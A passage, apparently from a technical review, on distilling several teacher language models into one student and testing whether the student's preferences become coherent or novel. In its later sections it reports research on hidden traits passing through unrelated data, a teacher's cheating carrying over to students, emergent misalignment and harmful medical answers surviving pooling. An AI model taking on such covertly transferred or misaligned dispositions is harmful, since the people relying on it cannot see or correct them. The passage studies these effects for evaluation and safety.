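Reflection also checked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model behaves like one expert or the other depending on cues in the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of performance. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the behaviour associated with the alignment expert. Reflection gives no figures for either result. The results suggest that ability carried over to mixed inputs better than behaviour did, and behaviour is what matters for preferences.

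The safety results fit this reading, but they have other explanations. Reinforcement learning had made the alignment expert refuse harmful requests 8.3 per cent more often than its starting model, in relative terms, and comply with harmless ones 10.5 per cent less often. Merging then lowered the refusal rate by 4.4 per cent and raised the compliance rate by 9.9 per cent. If the changes compound, the merged model refused harmful requests only 3.5 per cent more often than the starting model and complied with harmless ones almost as often. The alignment expert had scored every safety prompt, so a student that copied its teachers perfectly on each domain would have kept the expert's refusal rate. Either training on the agentic expert's tasks had changed the student's behaviour on safety prompts, or the student had not finished learning from the alignment expert.

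Harmful requests to a model using tools fall between the two domains. In conversations, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models that Reflection compared. In longer simulated tasks, where a malicious user began with a legitimate request and gradually pushed towards a harmful one, Beam complied 14.5 per cent of the time, and five of the twelve other models complied less often. This drop in rank is only weak evidence that Beam's caution depends on the setting, because the two evaluations use different scenarios and scoring, and the alignment expert's safety training included some tool-use tasks.

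Routing does not determine what a student does on inputs outside the training prompts, because the loss compares it with the teacher only on those prompts. Many different students can agree on all of them. Suppose model 1 answers memos, model 2 chats and model 3 code reviews, so the student has a consistent ranking in each domain. A user then pastes a memo about a code review into a chat. If the student weights the members by how closely the input resembles each domain, all three weights may be near 1/3. It then gives each of the majority's answers with probability of about 2/3, and the majority's cyclic preferences return. If the student instead switches sharply from one member to another, it keeps a consistent ranking on every input, but a small change in wording can reverse that ranking.

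Developers have proposed several ways to give the student a target on more of these inputs. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered, which in effect adds the old student to the group. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), teachers from other domains also assess each response, and each token's weight depends on how much they agree with the assigned teacher. *MOPD-Router* drops domain labels and weights all the teachers separately at every token, for example by how confident each one is.

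These methods are likely to help most with skills, because the confident teacher is often right about something like a step in a proof. When the question is which outcome is better, confidence measures only the strength of a teacher's preference. Weights that change from token to token could then make one sentence reflect one teacher's preference and the next sentence another's.

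## Training the student and checking how closely it copies the group

A student that copies its group exactly gives every answer with the same probability as the group. If an evaluator asks each question in a new conversation, the two have the same cycle rate, and the same utility function fits both equally well. A student more coherent than its group must therefore have copied it imperfectly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not be more accurate than the teacher. The evaluator must find out what kind of copying error made the student coherent, and whether the student stays coherent with more training and a new random seed.

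### How a poor copy can look coherent

In the running example, a linear pool of three firm models gives each of the majority's answers a probability of 2/3. The table compares an exact copy of that pool with three worse copies. The last two columns show how often the student's most likely answer matches the group's and the average divergence D(group ‖ student), the two measures of fidelity that Stanton and colleagues use.

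| Student | Probability of A over B, B over C, C over A | Cycle rate | Matching answers | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 33% | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Half-trained copy | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 26% | 3 of 3 | 0.03 |
| Copy with one answer reversed | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 22% | 2 of 3 | 0.08 |
| Copy of model 1 only, with some noise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 9% | 2 of 3 | 0.45 |

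The cycle rate falls as the student copies the group less closely. The half-trained student has the same likelier answer as the group on every question, but its choices are closer to random, and counting matches would miss this. A large question set can also hide reversed answers. If one triad in forty has a cyclic majority and the student reverses one answer in each of those triads, it still matches the group on 99.2 per cent of questions.

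With more training, a half-trained student's cycle rate climbs back towards 33 per cent as its divergence from the group falls. An evaluator can test for this by saving the student at several points during training and measuring its fidelity and cycle rate on the disputed triads each time. If the student becomes less coherent as its fidelity improves, its earlier coherence came from incomplete copying.

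Averaging can also raise coherence before distillation starts. Suppose ten members share one ranking, but training noise has given each of them a single answer that contradicts it and creates a cycle, each on a different question. Nine members outvote the tenth on every such question, so the majority has no cycles although every member has one. A student that copied the majority perfectly would be more coherent than any member, but all of the gain would come from pooling. To separate the effects of pooling and distillation, an evaluator needs to compare the members with the group, and then the group with the student.

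### Students that could match their teachers but didn't

Stanton and colleagues tested how well students match their teachers when the students have the capacity to do so. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities without the correct labels, as an engineer would have to do for preferences. When the teacher was an ensemble, they averaged its members' probabilities, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

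On an easy task, a small network was trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, then distilled into an identical network using up to several hundred thousand more images. With enough of them, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. On a harder task, with 100 classes of photograph, the teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a larger network. This student agreed with its teacher on far fewer than 99 per cent of test images, even with extra images from an image generator. With few distillation images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but it lost that advantage as it came to agree with its teacher more often.

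When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, higher fidelity was associated with slightly higher accuracy, though a significant gap in fidelity remained. The accuracy gap between the ensemble and the student widened as the researchers added networks to the ensemble.

They then looked for the cause of the mismatch. The student's limited capacity can't be the main reason, because students the same size as their teachers also failed to match them, and enlarging the student barely helped when the teacher was an ensemble. They found similar failures with another network design, a larger image dataset and a text classification task. Too little distillation data explained part of the problem, but they concluded that a key reason was that the training algorithm did not find the parameters that match the teacher, so the student disagreed with the teacher even on the training inputs.

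This matters for preferences because learning a cycle lowers the average loss very little, as the one-triad-in-forty example showed. A training run that stops short of the best fit could easily leave the cycle out, and the student would look more coherent for that reason alone. The choice of questions also matters. Stanton and colleagues got higher fidelity but lower accuracy when they distilled on images the teachers had not trained on than when they used the teachers' own training images. Using both sets worked best.

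Recent results for language models are mixed. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, distilled single teachers into students that wrote their own responses. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 42.0 to 64.1 on a set of mathematics tests, close to its teacher's 66.0. A 30-billion-parameter student improved only from 48.1 to 54.8, against its teacher's 70.5. Test scores are only indirect evidence of how closely a student copies its teacher, since two models can get the same score with different answers, but the larger student scored too far below its teacher to have matched it.

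### Why agreement between training runs is a different matter

Averaging and distillation can make separate training runs agree with each other, which is easy to mistake for coherence. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, define the inconsistency of a training procedure as

C = average of D( f(Θ, X) ‖ f(Θ′, X) )

where Θ and Θ′ are two models trained by the same procedure on the same data, and f gives a model's probabilities on a new input X. The models differ because of chance, for example in their starting weights or the order of the training examples. In experiments on image classifiers, procedures with lower inconsistency usually had a smaller gap between their performance on training data and on new data, as long as little randomness remained at the end of training. Methods that encouraged consistency also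 improved performance. Johnson and Zhang see this as a theoretical basis for ensembles and for co-distillation, in which networks train together and learn to match each other's outputs.

Inconsistency is the difference between two models' answers to the same question, while coherence depends on how well one model's answers to different questions fit together. Two students that both learn the cyclic majority exactly have an inconsistency of zero and a cycle rate of 1/3. If one student instead learns model 1's ranking and the other learns model 2's, each with 90 per cent reliability, both are quite coherent, with a cycle rate of 9 per cent, but the average divergence between them is about 1.2 nats.

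The measure still helps an engineer tell whether the result of a distillation is due to chance. If several runs from the same group all produce the same ranking, something about the group, the questions or the starting model favours it. If each run produces a different ranking, the result depends on chance, and the engineer cannot predict what the next student will prefer.

### Copying the spread of the members' predictions

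Most ensemble distillation trains the student on the average of the members' predictions. Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, found that this preserves much of an ensemble's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When labelling names in English text, single models had an average calibration error of 5.5 per cent, an ensemble of nine had 3.0, and a student of that ensemble had 3.3.

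An average does not show why the group is unsure. Three members that each give A a probability of 0.63 produce about the same average as two that give it 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. Preserving this distinction requires training the student on the spread of the members' predictions as well. Such a student is designed to reproduce the group's disagreement, so it is the opposite of a unified agent.

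Malinin and colleagues developed an early version, which treats the members' probabilities on each input as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The student predicts the distribution's parameters. If three members give one of two possible answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance is concentrated near 0 and 1, so it still shows the split. But if the student draws a probability independently for each question, its answers don't preserve which ones came from the same member, and its cycle rate is the same as the linear pool's.

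Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, say that learning the Dirichlet parameters is unstable. The main alternative, copying each member into its own small network, tends to lose much of the disagreement when the networks shrink. Their method treats each member i as

f_i(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀ z_i

where f_i(x) is the member's prediction on input x. A student network learns μ(x), the typical prediction, and Φ(x), which determines how the members can depart from it. The numbers in z_i belong to the member and stay the same for every input. After training, drawing a new z from a normal distribution creates an imaginary member that can answer every question. Park and colleagues report better estimates of uncertainty than earlier methods gave.

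Suppose the members in the running example are Bradley–Terry agents with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the method fits their log-odds perfectly. The typical prediction is then an even split on every question. Each imaginary member has consistent preferences, as a log pool of such members does. The method also preserves the spread among the members, but all six possible rankings are equally likely, so half the draws give a ranking that no real member holds. Three members are also very few for estimating a distribution, and Park and colleagues prove that their estimates converge only as the number of members grows.

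### Three teachers that rarely disagreed

The most detailed study of what goes wrong in ordinary distillation from several teachers is *Open-MOPD* by Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026). They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and instruction following, then trained three specialist teachers from that checkpoint by reinforcement learning. The student started from the same checkpoint and learned from the teachers by on-policy distillation, with each prompt routed to the teacher for its domain. The domain labels were always correct, so no prompt went to the wrong teacher.

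| Model | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 25.67 |
| One student, all three teachers | 28.05 |
| Three students, one teacher each | 31.55 |
| The three teachers | 32.35 |

Students that copied a single teacher scored 0.80 points lower than their teachers on average, and the student that combined all three teachers scored another 3.50 points lower. This second drop was largest in instruction following, where the combined student scored 6.16 points below the single-teacher student, compared with 1.89 points in mathematics.

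To test whether conflict between the teachers caused the loss, Gao and colleagues had all three score every token that the student wrote. They measured disagreement on a token as

c = (highest log-probability from any teacher) − (lowest log-probability from any teacher)

The average disagreement between teachers was 0.126 nats, and only 0.62 per cent of tokens exceeded 1 nat, where one teacher considers the token about 2.7 times as likely as another does. That share was 3.9 per cent on instruction following and 0.31 per cent on mathematics. Removing the most disputed 1, 5 or 20 per cent of tokens from training lowered the total score by 0.52, 0.73 or 0.75 points respectively. Training on a "consensus target" lowered it by 0.83 points. This target used the average of all three teachers' log-probabilities wherever they differed by at most 1 nat, and the assigned teacher's log-probability on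 the remaining tokens. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a student trains on a compromise between teachers that strongly disagree.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the main problem was how training effort was divided. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3 per cent of the total, but their responses averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code, so they supplied only 0.99 per cent of the tokens in the loss. The researchers multiplied the weight of those tokens by about 33, then shifted weight towards whichever domain still had the largest gap between student and teacher. They also updated the student's probabilities before each of the several training steps on a batch. With all three changes, the combined student scored 31.24, close to the single-teacher students. Part of the rise came from moving to larger batches with four training steps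 each. The unmodified method scored 29.28 in that setting, so the three changes added about 2 points.

The division of effort matters for preferences because it can override the weights the engineer chose. Even if three members have equal weight, one with short answers would barely affect the student. The student could then mostly copy one member with long answers and look very coherent, like the last row of the first table. An engineer should count tokens per member, as well as prompts, before concluding that distillation unified the group's preferences.

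The low average disagreement is weaker evidence about preferences. The teachers differed mostly in skill and came from the same checkpoint, so there was little reason for their preferences to differ. Averaging over tokens also hides isolated differences. If two teachers differ by 5 nats on the single token that states a preference, in a response of 10,000 tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats.

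### Evidence that conflict does matter

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* reaches a different conclusion, using different teachers and a different measure of conflict.

| | Gao and colleagues | *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Mathematics, code, instruction following | Mathematics, code, medicine |
| Where the teachers come from | The student's own starting checkpoint | A 4-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code, a separate 8-billion-parameter one for medicine |
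| Measure of conflict | Difference between teachers' log-probabilities | Whether training updates point in opposing directions |
| Main finding | Teachers rarely differ much | Medical updates often conflict with the others |

A gradient gives the direction in which a training step changes the student's parameters. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step to reduce one loss increases the other. The gradients for mathematics and code rarely conflicted, and a student trained on both matched or beat the single-domain students. Pairing either with medicine produced conflicts in many layers, especially late in training. The student's medical score started at 41.0. It rose to 47.9 when the student learned from the medical teacher alone, but dropped to 39.5 when it learned medicine and mathematics together.

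Small disagreements between teachers can still push a student in opposite directions. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, one teacher gives it 0.55 and another 0.45. The teachers differ by 0.2 nats, well under Gao's threshold, but one raises the student's probability and the other lowers it. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, batches where the teachers pulled more strongly in opposite directions also had more gradient conflicts. Between the fifth of batches with the weakest opposing pull and the fifth with the strongest, the share with conflicts rose from 24 to 40 per cent in mathematics and from 46 to 76 per cent in medicine.

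Besides weighting tokens by how far the teachers agree, the proposed fix corrects the gradients. The training algorithm computes the gradient g′ that another domain's teacher would produce on the same response, and where it conflicts with the assigned teacher's gradient g, it uses

g̃ = g − α (g·g′ / ‖g′‖²) g′

With α = 1, this removes the whole conflicting part. A lower α keeps some of it so that the update keeps at least a set fraction of its original length. The medical score then rose to 48.2 when medicine was trained alongside mathematics and 47.8 alongside code, about as good as learning medicine alone.

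Neither explanation rules out the other. The researchers also tried Gao's balancing method on their own teachers. With medicine and code combined, it raised the medical score to about 47.3, recovering most of the loss without treating conflict directly. With all three domains, the medical score was 38.8, lower than with plain routing. The medical teacher also comes from a different and larger model, so part of its conflict with the others may reflect differences in style or confidence.

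A third approach comes from Lin and colleagues, who first found that a student learns about as well when its reward is only +1 or −1, depending on whether its teacher gives a token a higher or lower probability than it does. The tokens that matter are a small set on which teacher and student differ strongly. Rewarding fewer than 1.5 per cent of the tokens was enough to train one student. Adding fewer than 5 per cent of tokens with rewards that pushed it away from its teacher cut its average score from 64.3 to 40.3, slightly below the untrained student's 42.0. Lin and colleagues studied disagreements between teacher and student, while Gao and colleagues measured disagreements between teachers, but Lin's results still weaken the argument that conflict can be ignored because it affects less than 1 per cent of tokens.

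Their consensus rule has every teacher score every token. The reward is +1 if all the teachers give the token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if they all give it a lower one. If they disagree, the student follows the teacher for that domain, unless this would take it more than 0.8 nats (a factor of about 2.2 in probability) from another teacher, in which case the reward is 0. The rule beat plain routing on all nine benchmarks, with the largest gain on a coding test, from 27.9 to 32.9. When they set the limit to 0 nats, over 90 per cent of tokens eventually received no reward, and the scores were about the same as with plain routing.

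If this rule were applied to preferences, the student's answers to disputed questions would depend heavily on its starting model. Suppose that one member picks A over B with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.1, and the student starts at 0.5. With a limit of 0, the student gets no reward on this question and stays at 0.5. With a limit of 0.8 and the question assigned to the first member, it moves to about 0.6 and stops. If the starting model had a consistent ranking, the student might keep that ranking on the disputed questions and so look as if it had reconciled the members' preferences.

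### Control students

A student can be coherent for several ordinary reasons, and the experimenter needs control students to tell them apart. The control students should match the main student in size, starting model, questions and amount of training.

| Control | Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model, untrained | Its ranking and the main student's | The ranking was there before distillation |
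| One student per member | Each student and its own member | Distillation raises coherence even without a conflict |
| A student of a group whose members agree | Its gain in coherence and the main student's | Any group of teachers would give the same gain |
| A student of an unrelated group | How well each student matches the main group | The match only reflects preferences that most models share |

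The single-member students test the conjecture by Ajayi and colleagues that distillation by itself makes preferences more coherent. If each gains about as much coherence over its member as the main student gains over its group, combining members has added nothing. These students also show the highest fidelity the training can achieve. Gao and colleagues needed this control to separate the 0.80 points lost in copying from the 3.50 lost in combining.

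The agreeing group is harder to build, because members that agree usually give a more confident target. The experimenter can avoid this by setting how often members follow their rankings. Suppose three members all rank the projects A, B, C and answer according to that ranking 2/3 of the time. Their linear pool gives A over B, B over C and A over C a probability of 2/3 each. The conflicting group in the running example gives the same probabilities, except that it prefers C to A. The two targets are therefore equally uncertain and differ only in the direction of one answer. An exact copy of the agreeing group has a cycle rate of 22 per cent, against 33 per cent for the conflicting group. If both students have a cycle rate of 22 per cent, the one trained on the conflicting group has probably reversed one of its group's answers.

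The closest published example of an agreeing group is the pair of mathematics and code teachers in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*. The student trained on both scored 46.1 in mathematics and 61.2 in code, compared with 44.3 and 60.9 for the single-domain students. Combining teachers can therefore improve a student even when there is little conflict to resolve. The two teachers' training updates were compatible, but nobody tested whether the teachers had the same preferences.

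The control, a student distilled from an unrelated group, follows Stanton and colleagues, who distilled a second student from an independent teacher in the same way. They warn that accurate models agree because both are often right. Models that share most of their preferences will also agree, even without copying. In the simulated citizens' assembly of Mazeika and colleagues, the student already matched the majority on 73.2 per cent of questions before training, so only the rise above that level can count as copying.

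## Looking for dispositions that no member had

A student can match its group on every training question and still make choices elsewhere that none of the members would make. The pooling rule may have created the choice before training began. The training questions may have been consistent with several choices, and the student learned one that no member would make. Or the student may have picked up a member's trait through text unrelated to it, in which case the disposition only looks new because nobody tested the member for it. An evaluator has to tell these cases apart because each needs a different remedy, such as another pooling rule, more training questions or the removal of a member.

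### Choices that the pooling rule creates

Suppose that two members with equal weight answer a question that has three possible answers, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Member 2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Linear pool | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.39 |
| Log pool | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

If two members have different favourite answers and almost never give each other's favourite, but each gives a third answer, Z, 39 per cent of the time, then both the linear pool and the log pool rank Z first, though neither member does. With the linear pool, the student's behaviour looks new only under some settings. A student that samples its answers gives Z 39 per cent of the time, exactly as often as each member. If the student always gives its likeliest answer, it gives Z every time, whereas the members would never give Z under that setting. With the log pool, the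 student gives Z more often than the members under both settings.

The new choice can come with more coherence. Suppose an evaluator asks about pairs and the members choose in proportion to the probabilities above. Member 1 then picks Z over X 39 per cent of the time, and member 2 does so 97.5 per cent of the time. Their linear pool picks Z over X 68 per cent of the time, picks Z over Y equally often, and splits evenly between X and Y. A single ranking fits all three results, so a student that copied this group would have coherent preferences, with a top answer that neither member ranks first.

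Flouro and Chadwick claim that pooling always moderates extreme answers. The pooled probability of an unsafe answer should be lower than the highest probability any member gives it, as long as another member with positive weight gives it less. Their proof, like the one for their claim about the pooled loss, covers only the linear pool. If member 2 gives Z 0.38 and Y 0.61, their condition holds, but the log pool gives Z 0.71, more than either member does. If Z were a harmful answer that both members usually avoid, a student of the log pool would give it most of the time.

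If every member gives x a higher probability than y, so do the weighted average and the weighted product of their probabilities. An answer that every member ranks last therefore cannot rank first in either pool, and a student that prefers such an answer did not learn that preference from the pool.

Some other rules lack this limit. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a student on what several fine-tuned models agree about. One of their rules compares the members with the model they all started from. If every member has raised an answer's probability, or every member has lowered it, the rule keeps the smallest change. If the members have moved it in different directions, the rule restores the starting model's probability. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

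| | x | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Member 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Member 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Pooled score before rescaling | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Both members prefer x to y, but the pool prefers y to x, as the starting model did. An evaluator who tested only the members and the student would think the preference for y originated in the student.

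Averaging does more damage when the student's output is a number. In a standard example from imitation learning, a car approaches a tree. One driver steers 30 degrees to the left and another steers 30 degrees to the right. A student that outputs one angle a and trains on the squared error has an average loss of

½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

This is smallest at a = 0, so the student drives straight into the tree, which both drivers would rank last. A student with separate probabilities for left, straight and right would learn 50, 0 and 50 per cent. Language models give every token its own probability, so they mostly avoid this failure on a single choice. The failure can still occur over several choices if the student averages its members at every step, because the student may then start one member's manoeuvre and finish with the other's.

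An evaluator can find all of these cases without training a student, by questioning the pooled group directly. If the group shows a disposition that no member has, the pooling rule created it, and better training would only make the student copy it more accurately.

### Choices that the training questions leave open

The loss compares the student with its group only on the training questions. Flouro and Chadwick argue that a large enough student can match its target exactly on any finite set of training inputs, but caution that this guarantees nothing on other inputs.

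Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agents had learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues pointed out more generally that correct feedback doesn't prevent this, because a wrong goal can earn the same feedback as the right one.

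In distillation, the student is trained to match the group's answers rather than to earn a reward. Suppose every member prefers whichever project helps more people, and in every training question that project also has the larger budget. A student that always picks the larger budget then has the same loss as one that always picks the project that helps more people. If an evaluator later asks about a cheap project that helps many people and an expensive one that helps few, every member and the pooled group pick the cheap one, but the student that learned to pick larger budgets picks the expensive one. It has a preference for large budgets that no member had.

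If a few training questions broke the pattern, following the false rule would raise a student's loss. Suppose that one question in a hundred does so, and that the group picks the cheap project there 90 per cent of the time. A student that instead picks the expensive one 90 per cent of the time has an extra loss of 0.018 nats per question, averaged over the whole training set. That is more than ten times the 0.0014 nats by which a student reduced its loss when it learned a cycle found in one comparison in forty. A network with limited capacity is thus more likely to drop a false rule than to learn a rare cycle, provided that someone has thought to include the right questions.

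Language models also generalise from narrow training in ways nobody intended. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated prompts, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In another of their experiments, a model trained on bird names behaved in unrelated contexts as if it were in the nineteenth century. This happened because the names were archaic, which the researchers had at first overlooked.

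This is good evidence that narrow training can change broad dispositions, but it does not involve distilling a group. One model learned from one kind of example, so there were no members to compare it with and no pooled target. It also does not prove that the training created the disposition. A language model has read a great deal of text by and about malicious people, and the training may have brought out a character that it could already imitate.

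For a group, the more immediate worry is that a member trained on narrow data already has a broad disposition that nobody has looked for, and that the student learns it. Narang and colleagues give a controlled example with a narrower harm. They combined four teachers, all trained to classify what users of a voice assistant wanted, and deliberately trained some of them on bad medical advice as well. One pooling rule gave a token a high score only if at least three teachers supported it. Under that rule, the student gave 1 bad medical answer out of 80 when one teacher had the bad training, 13 when two did, and 36 when three did.

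Repeating the distillation with different random seeds can show that the training questions left a choice open, if some students prefer large budgets and others prefer helping people. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that the questions settled the choice, since every seed may favour the same simple rule. Checking for this requires training again with added questions on which the suspected rule and the members' actual preferences give different answers.

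### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Members can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A researcher gives a teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and collects its responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a student on these responses and asks it about the trait. Cloud and colleagues removed every explicit reference to the trait from the data, and the students still acquired it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

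Their theorem says that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher on average, whatever the inputs are. A squared-error loss shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εd the teacher's parameters, where d is the direction in which the teacher's own training moved it. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on some input with respect to its parameters. For small ε, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJd. A training step with learning rate η then changes the student's parameters by

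s = ηε JᵀJd

The component of this step in the teacher's direction is

s · d = ηε ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The input never had to mention cats. It only had to be an input on which the teacher's training had changed its outputs at all.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that were not used in its training. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 54.3 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the teacher's learning rate was too high and its weights moved too far from the shared starting point, the student's accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent, although the teacher's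 was still 94.8 per cent. The theorem covers only one small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the transfer in longer runs of the digit experiment to an alignment that lasts from step to step.

Models that start from different parameters have different matrices J, so the argument no longer applies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose developers trained several versions with different starting parameters and data orders. They trained students on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal, then counted the runs in which the student's probability of naming that animal was higher than every control student's.

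| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

The medians exclude failed runs, so typical transfer between unrelated models is even weaker than the medians. Transfer between them still happens more often than chance would predict. The last row has 5,010 successful runs, whereas 95 per cent of random reshufflings would produce fewer than 586. A shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary for it.

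Researchers disagree about which training methods allow the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes it to the student learning one steering vector, a fixed vector added to its internal activations. It reports that the effect occurs only with low-rank training, which limits the number of independent directions in the change to each parameter matrix. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the parameters with an ordinary optimiser, so low-rank training is not always necessary.

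Developers who merge specialists usually create the conditions under which transfer is strongest. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), for instance, starts all of its experts and the student from one base checkpoint. On-policy training doesn't prevent transfer either. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents and trained them on the teacher's token probabilities, after screening out any text that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. The students still acquired the preference, partly through the probabilities, because tokens related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the researchers removed 43 tokens that spelled ten animals' names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply but remained above the control level. A teacher that scores only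 mathematics in a routed merger could therefore still influence the student's preferences outside mathematics.

Distillation can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of episodes of a game. Letter-counting ability also passed from teacher to student, raising the student's accuracy from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent.

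In all of these experiments, the researchers had given the teacher the disposition. An evaluator who didn't know this and had tested the teacher only on the kind of data it produced for training would have called the student's disposition new.

### What happens to hidden traits with several teachers

The squared-error argument extends to a group whose members share a starting model. If member j has weight β_j and moved in direction d_j, a student trained on the average of their outputs takes a step whose component in member i's direction is

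s · d_i = ηε Σ_j β_j (Jd_j) · (Jd_i)

Suppose that two members have equal weight and changed their outputs by equal amounts. If the changes are the same, the student moves towards both members as fast as it would towards one alone. If the changes are unrelated, it moves towards each at half that speed, and if they are opposite, it does not move. To a first approximation, then, pooling preserves traits that the members share, weakens traits that only one has, and cancels opposed traits.

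The sizes do not follow this simple pattern in practice. Under the formula, about three quarters of the pull should remain if a quarter of the training data comes from a teacher without the trait, but Schrodi and colleagues found that such a mixture almost eliminated the transfer. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which cites their result, reports the opposite for a trait that appears only after a trigger in the prompt. With a fixed number of examples from the biased teacher, adding clean data could strengthen the trait. A small weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a member passes on only a small part of its hidden traits.

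Chauhan and Shah tested groups of teachers with different random starting weights in the digit experiment, by averaging the teachers' extra outputs.

| Teachers | Digits the student classifies correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 19.8% |

The averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digits as before, so the paper concludes that the teachers' incompatible starting points caused the drop. Every teacher could read digits, yet the student lost most of this ability. The result comes from a small network with random starting weights. Specialists fine-tuned from one language model share a starting point, so they would not interfere in this way.

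Narang and colleagues ran the closest experiment with language models. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B as teachers, both to end their answers with a joke. One also trained on number sequences from a model with a hidden preference for pandas, and the other on sequences from a model that preferred eagles. They then generated new answers with the rule that falls back on the starting model when teachers disagree, and trained a fresh student on those answers. The student ended 86.17 per cent of its answers with a joke and named pandas or eagles only 0.55 percentage points more often than the starting model did. The figures for the pooled teachers were 88.30 per cent and 1.56 points. Training one student on both datasets, or averaging the teachers' parameter changes, kept more of the hidden preferences.

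In this experiment, the members had private preferences that were nearly absent from the student, and the copying step added nothing measurable. The researchers looked only for preferences for the two animals they had planted, so the result cannot rule out a disposition that neither member had. Their rule also keeps the starting model's answer when members conflict. If two members disagreed about which outcome to pursue, a student trained this way could have consistent preferences that belong to neither.

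### Traits that the teacher was not given

Students sometimes acquire a different trait from the one researchers gave their teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instructed each teacher to love one of 30 colours, cities or animals, trained students on unrelated output, and then compared the students' probabilities for all 30 answers with those of the original model. In 678 of 900 evaluations, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it was usually closely related to that favourite. Compared with a control student, a student of a teacher that loved vermilion gained 10.89 nats for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion.

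The student's love of red may be a copied side effect of the teacher's instruction rather than a new disposition. A teacher told to love vermilion may also become more likely to name red, and the measure can't rule this out because it compares the student with models that lacked the instruction. Asking the teacher the same ten questions would separate the two explanations. If the teacher's probability of naming red had not risen, this would be the clearest case so far of distillation creating a preference.

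A student might also acquire the opposite of its teacher's preference. A teacher that hates owls may represent owls internally as strongly as one that loves them, and a student that picked up the topic without the attitude would become more likely to name owls as its favourite. Earlier studies of preference transfer used teachers that favour the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), so they would miss this case.

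Zhao and Zhong also instructed single teachers to have two favourite colours at once. They sorted the colour pairs by whether the two instructions moved the model's activations in similar or opposite directions.

| | Similar directions | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
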